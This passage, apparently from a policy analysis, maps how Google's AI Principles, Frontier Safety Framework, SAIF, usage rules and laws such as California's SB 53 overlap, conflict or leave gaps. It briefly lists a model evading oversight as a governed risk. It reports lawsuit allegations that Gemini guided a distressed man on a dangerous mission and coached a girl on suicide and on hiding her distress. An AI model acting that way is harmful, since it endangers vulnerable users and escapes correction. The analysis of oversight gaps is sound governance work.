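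The board also opposed Arjuna's proposal on misinformation in April 2024, partly because the AI Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google deleted that list less than ten months later. Shareholders who had voted against the proposal because of the list had no say in its deletion.

Alphabet did more about AI falsehoods after the 2024 vote. It told shareholders in 2026 that it had published a new set of factual accuracy tests in November 2025 and was developing a tool to identify altered images. Google had strong commercial reasons to make its answers more accurate, since people stop using a search engine they don't trust. The vote may have helped, but the board didn't connect it to this work in its reply.

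Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 under the antitrust settlement. The analysis of the 2026 meeting cites the committee as evidence that SHARE's proposal for board oversight of AI moved the company, but the proposal complains about the October changes, so SHARE must have written it after them. If anything, the episode suggests that shareholders got more from a court case than from several years of votes.

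The record therefore mostly supports the argument that proposals are futile as a way to make Alphabet act. They have been more useful for getting the board to commit itself in writing. The board's replies to the 2024 proposals gave investors additional specific assurances to compare with what Alphabet did later. Federal rules also prohibit materially misleading statements in proxy materials, so the board has to be more careful in these replies than in a blog post.

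Nobody has yet used a proposal this way for the FSF. A shareholder could ask the board to report which body accepts the remaining risk when a model reaches a CCL, and whether any directors hear about it before release. Alphabet might try to exclude the request as ordinary business. If it reached the ballot, it would need about one outside vote in eight to qualify for a second year. The proposal on AI data has twice exceeded that share.

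## Where the layers overlap, conflict or leave a gap

Shareholders can't make Google fix its AI rules, so how well the current rules fit together matters a good deal. Two layers overlap when both govern the same act, and they conflict when they lead to different decisions about it. A gap is an act that no layer governs.

The balancing test in Google's AI Principles covers everything the company develops, and Google reviews every AI launch, so strictly speaking there are no gaps. But the test is so general that it settles very little. The table therefore lists the most relevant clause of the principles for each risk, along with any more specific rule found elsewhere. A dash means there is no more specific rule.

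| Risk | AI Principles | Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) | Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | User and content rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Balancing test | CBRN thresholds | — | Bans on terrorism and on guides to building weapons | Overlap |
| Help with a major cyberattack | Balancing test | Cyber threshold | — | Ban on malware | Overlap, with a possible conflict over competitors' models |
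| Theft of a model's weights | Promote security | Recommended security levels | Access controls and an inventory | — | Overlap |
| A model that evades oversight | Human oversight | Stealth and situational awareness threshold | Limits on what agents may do | — | Overlap |
| A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak one person's email | Promote privacy and security | — | Filters and limited permissions | Ban on attacks on security | Overlap |
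| A fake video of a politician | Safeguards against harmful outcomes | — | — | Ban on misleading election claims | One specific rule |
| A chatbot that deepens a user's delusions | Safeguards against harmful outcomes | — | — | No instructions for self-harm | Partial gap |
| A lawful military use | Oversight and due diligence | — | — | Contract terms that Google cannot enforce | Gap once Google has signed |
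| Many AI agents that disrupt a market together | Balancing test | — | Limits on each agent | — | Gap |

Most overlaps are useful because one layer may catch a problem that another misses. The conflict over cyberattacks and the gaps near the bottom of the table are harder to justify.

### Two tests for the same release

Under the AI Principles, Google deploys AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. Under the FSF, once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google asks whether the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. The FSF does not list benefits among the considerations for that decision, although a general note on proportionality mentions "balancing safety with innovation". It does list competitors' models, which Google DeepMind counts in favor of a release if they are similarly capable and "have few mitigations".

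The two tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose a new Gemini model would speed up vaccine research enough to save thousands of lives, but would also give a person of modest means real help with a pathogen, and Google cannot get its safeguards to work. A reviewer applying the principles might decide that the benefits were large enough to justify release. Under the FSF, the remaining risk could still be unacceptable, in which case Google could not release the model.

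The clause on competitors' models can produce the opposite result. Suppose another Gemini model has reached the cyber CCL, a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and Google's analysts estimate the effects of a release over one year. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Everything done with Gemini | Only what Gemini would add |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | $400 million | $30 million |
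| Harm from cyberattacks | $300 million | $20 million |

The figures on the right are much smaller because most customers, and most criminals, would otherwise have used the competitor's model.

A reviewer working under the FSF could conclude from the $20 million that the release adds little harm, and accept the risk. The principles don't specify which column to use, but few people would call the margin substantial in either one. The benefits exceed the harm by a third in the left column and by half in the right. Google could therefore release the model under the FSF but not under its principles.

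A reviewer who wanted to approve the model could appear to resolve this conflict by comparing the $400 million benefit on the left with the $20 million of harm on the right, which would make the benefits twenty times the harm. This comparison is a mistake because it counts benefits that customers would have had without Gemini but leaves out harm that criminals would have done without it. Google does not warn reviewers against this mistake in either document.

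### Which test prevails

Google has not published an order of priority between the FSF and the AI Principles. The most sensible reading is that a release has to pass both. A bad result under the FSF is enough to stop an external release. After a good result, launch reviewers could still refuse the release under the AI Principles if the benefits were too small. On this reading, Google would not release either the vaccine model or the cyber model externally.

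In practice the FSF probably has more influence than the principles. Google writes down its assessment against each threshold, publishes at least a summary, and can face a penalty in California for breaking its own procedure. It publishes no comparable record of how it balanced a model's benefits and risks. A team that wanted to launch the cyber model could cite a documented finding, while a colleague who objected could cite only one sentence from the principles and a personal estimate.

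### The limits of comparing with competitors

Google lists competitors' models as a consideration only for misuse, not for deploying models that reach the thresholds for AI research or for stealth and situational awareness. That makes sense, since a competitor's badly supervised model does not make Google's own model easier to control.

Even for misuse, the comparison is most convincing if anyone can download the competitor's weights, because nobody can take those copies back. If the competitor runs the model on its own servers, it can fix jailbreaks, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic briefly had to do with two models in June 2026. Gemini could then become the easiest model for attackers to use. Google may revise a safety case after release, but the FSF doesn't specifically require a new review when the competitor's model that helped justify the release gets better safeguards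 or is withdrawn.

SB 53 allows a narrower comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes information that the public can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". That covers information found in a textbook but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. Google could therefore accept a risk under the FSF because of a competitor's model and still have to treat it as a catastrophic risk under state law.

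### Harm to one user at a time

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after long conversations with Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026, in the first wrongful death case over the chatbot. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the allegations. Gavalas, who was going through a divorce, came to think of a voice version of Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The suit alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. He went to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, but it never appeared. He died a few days later.

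These are allegations, and Google disputes part of this account. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that a spokesperson also described the conversations as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play.

The FSF offered Gavalas no protection. The harmful manipulation threshold did not apply because nobody was misusing Gemini against him, just as nobody is when a distressed teenager confides in the app. The attack alleged in the suit would also have been hard to fit into the FSF's domains, since it involved neither an unconventional weapon nor hacking. Google's rules for the Gemini app did apply, and the app's safeguards included the hotline referrals. Monitoring might also have helped, but the family's lawyer said it was unclear whether Google's human reviewers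 ever received the most alarming conversations.

About a month after the suit, Google's product safety and mental health teams announced changes to Gemini. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) wrote in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini would give users in a potential crisis a one-touch connection to a hotline and keep the option visible for the rest of the conversation. Google had also trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs, which is directly relevant to a case like this one. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* linked the announcement to the lawsuits, while Google presented it as part of its long-term work. Jones Bell and Richardson did not mention the FSF, and they listed protections against emotional dependence only for minors, so those protections would not have covered a 36-year-old man.

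A second lawsuit concerns a 13-year-old girl and a different product. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her lawyers allege that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Her father intervened in time. She had been using AI Mode, part of Google Search, on a school laptop. Google's published output guidelines are for the Gemini app, and an outsider can't tell from them exactly which rules AI Mode was supposed to follow.

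Her lawyers blame Gemini 3 Flash, whose frontier assessment relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Better frontier tests would probably not have helped her, because a model that is no use to a terrorist can still respond badly to an unhappy child.

Separate cases like these can add up to a great deal of harm. If a product with 500 million users seriously injured one in a million of them annually, it would injure 500 people a year. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people from a "single incident", so 500 separate injuries would not count. The FSF has no single-incident rule, but its misuse thresholds were designed to measure what a model lets an attacker do, not what happens to ordinary users.

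Google could borrow the FSF's method for its consumer products by setting a level of psychological harm it considers unacceptable, testing for it before release and writing down why the remaining risk is low enough. This might be better than adding a mental health CCL to the FSF, because clinicians know more about suicide than cyberattack specialists do, and stronger security for the weights would not have helped Gavalas.

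### A severe risk outside the four domains

In its February 2026 progress report, Google describes its research on AI agents that do business with one another at speeds "beyond direct human oversight". Another study is about networks of agents that can do together what none could do alone. The researchers recommend controlled markets for agents and "systemic circuit breakers".

Suppose ten thousand companies let Gemini agents manage their spare cash, and a false rumor leads all the agents to sell the same bonds within a minute, crashing the market. No agent has helped an attacker, deceived its owner or escaped anyone's control, so none of the FSF's domains clearly applies. SAIF would limit how much each agent could sell without approval, but ten thousand small sales could still cause the crash.

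Google has to review the FSF at least once a year. Until it adds a domain for this kind of failure, the risk falls to the balancing test and individual product reviews, where a reviewer sees one agent at a time.

### Who can stop a release

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity found four questions that the FSF's governance section does not answer. The table lists them alongside what Google has published elsewhere.

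| Question | Google's published answer |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for which decisions? | The Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other reviews cover applications. An unnamed "governance function" accepts severe risks. |
| How does escalation work? | Google says it has escalation procedures but does not describe them. |
| Who can block a deployment? | By implication, the forum and the governance function, because a release needs their approval. |
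| What happens when internal teams disagree? | No current rule. In 2018, Google sent the hardest cases to a council of senior executives. |

Google's position is therefore better than the FSF alone suggests, because a forum that has to approve releases can presumably refuse them. But Google does not publish who sits on the forum, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members are also responsible for the model's commercial success. The forum's authority over "model releases" also may not cover high-risk uses inside the company, some of which need approval too.

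The GovAI researcher also criticized the lack of outside accountability. Under the FSF, Google involves external experts "as needed", but doesn't commit to when it will consult them or what it will show them. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google has used independent testers for its recent frontier models, but it could stop without violating the FSF.

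Google may have avoided naming committees because it reorganizes them often, but it could still describe the role and its powers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document from an AI evaluation group, covers defining responsibilities and giving staff adequate resources. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties in SB 53, requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to internal governance. The section does not require names, so Google's single paragraph may be enough to comply.

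SB 53 gives some dissenting employees another route. Large developers must let staff who work on critical safety risks anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An evaluator who lost an argument about a model could use this process to reach people above the forum, though perhaps only after the model was public.

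### Which rules anyone can enforce

The AI Principles, SAIF and the annual progress reports are voluntary, and outsiders have no direct way to make Google follow them. Customers can enforce the promises in their contracts, but the usage policies mostly bind the customers. Courts can hold Google liable for harm regardless of its own rules. Gavalas's family wants damages and an order requiring Google to add safety features around suicide, Enterprise AI World reported. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling does not make Google liable.

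California and the EU have turned parts of the FSF into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires Google to follow its published framework, release summaries of its risk assessments no later than the model itself, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If Google materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the voluntary code that accompanies the act the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that a company following the code's safety chapter must carry out a full risk management process before it releases one of the most advanced models in the EU. Google can therefore use its FSF assessments as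 evidence that it has met a legal duty.

Gemini 4 Argon shows how the deadline in California's SB 53 could matter. Google gave the model to cybersecurity defenders 13 days before the date on its model card. The law exempts early access only if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Whether Google met the deadline depends on the purpose of that access, whether Google had already published the summaries elsewhere, and whether the law covers Argon at all.

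California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The FSF has no compute minimum, so Google's commitments on smaller models may still be voluntary. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harmful manipulation, lawful federal activity and cyberattacks that people closely direct. It is unclear whether California could enforce the parts of the FSF that go beyond that definition.

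Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for a breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The attorney general could probably prove that Google had released a model without a required safety case, but would find it much harder to prove that a risk Google had judged acceptable was unacceptable.
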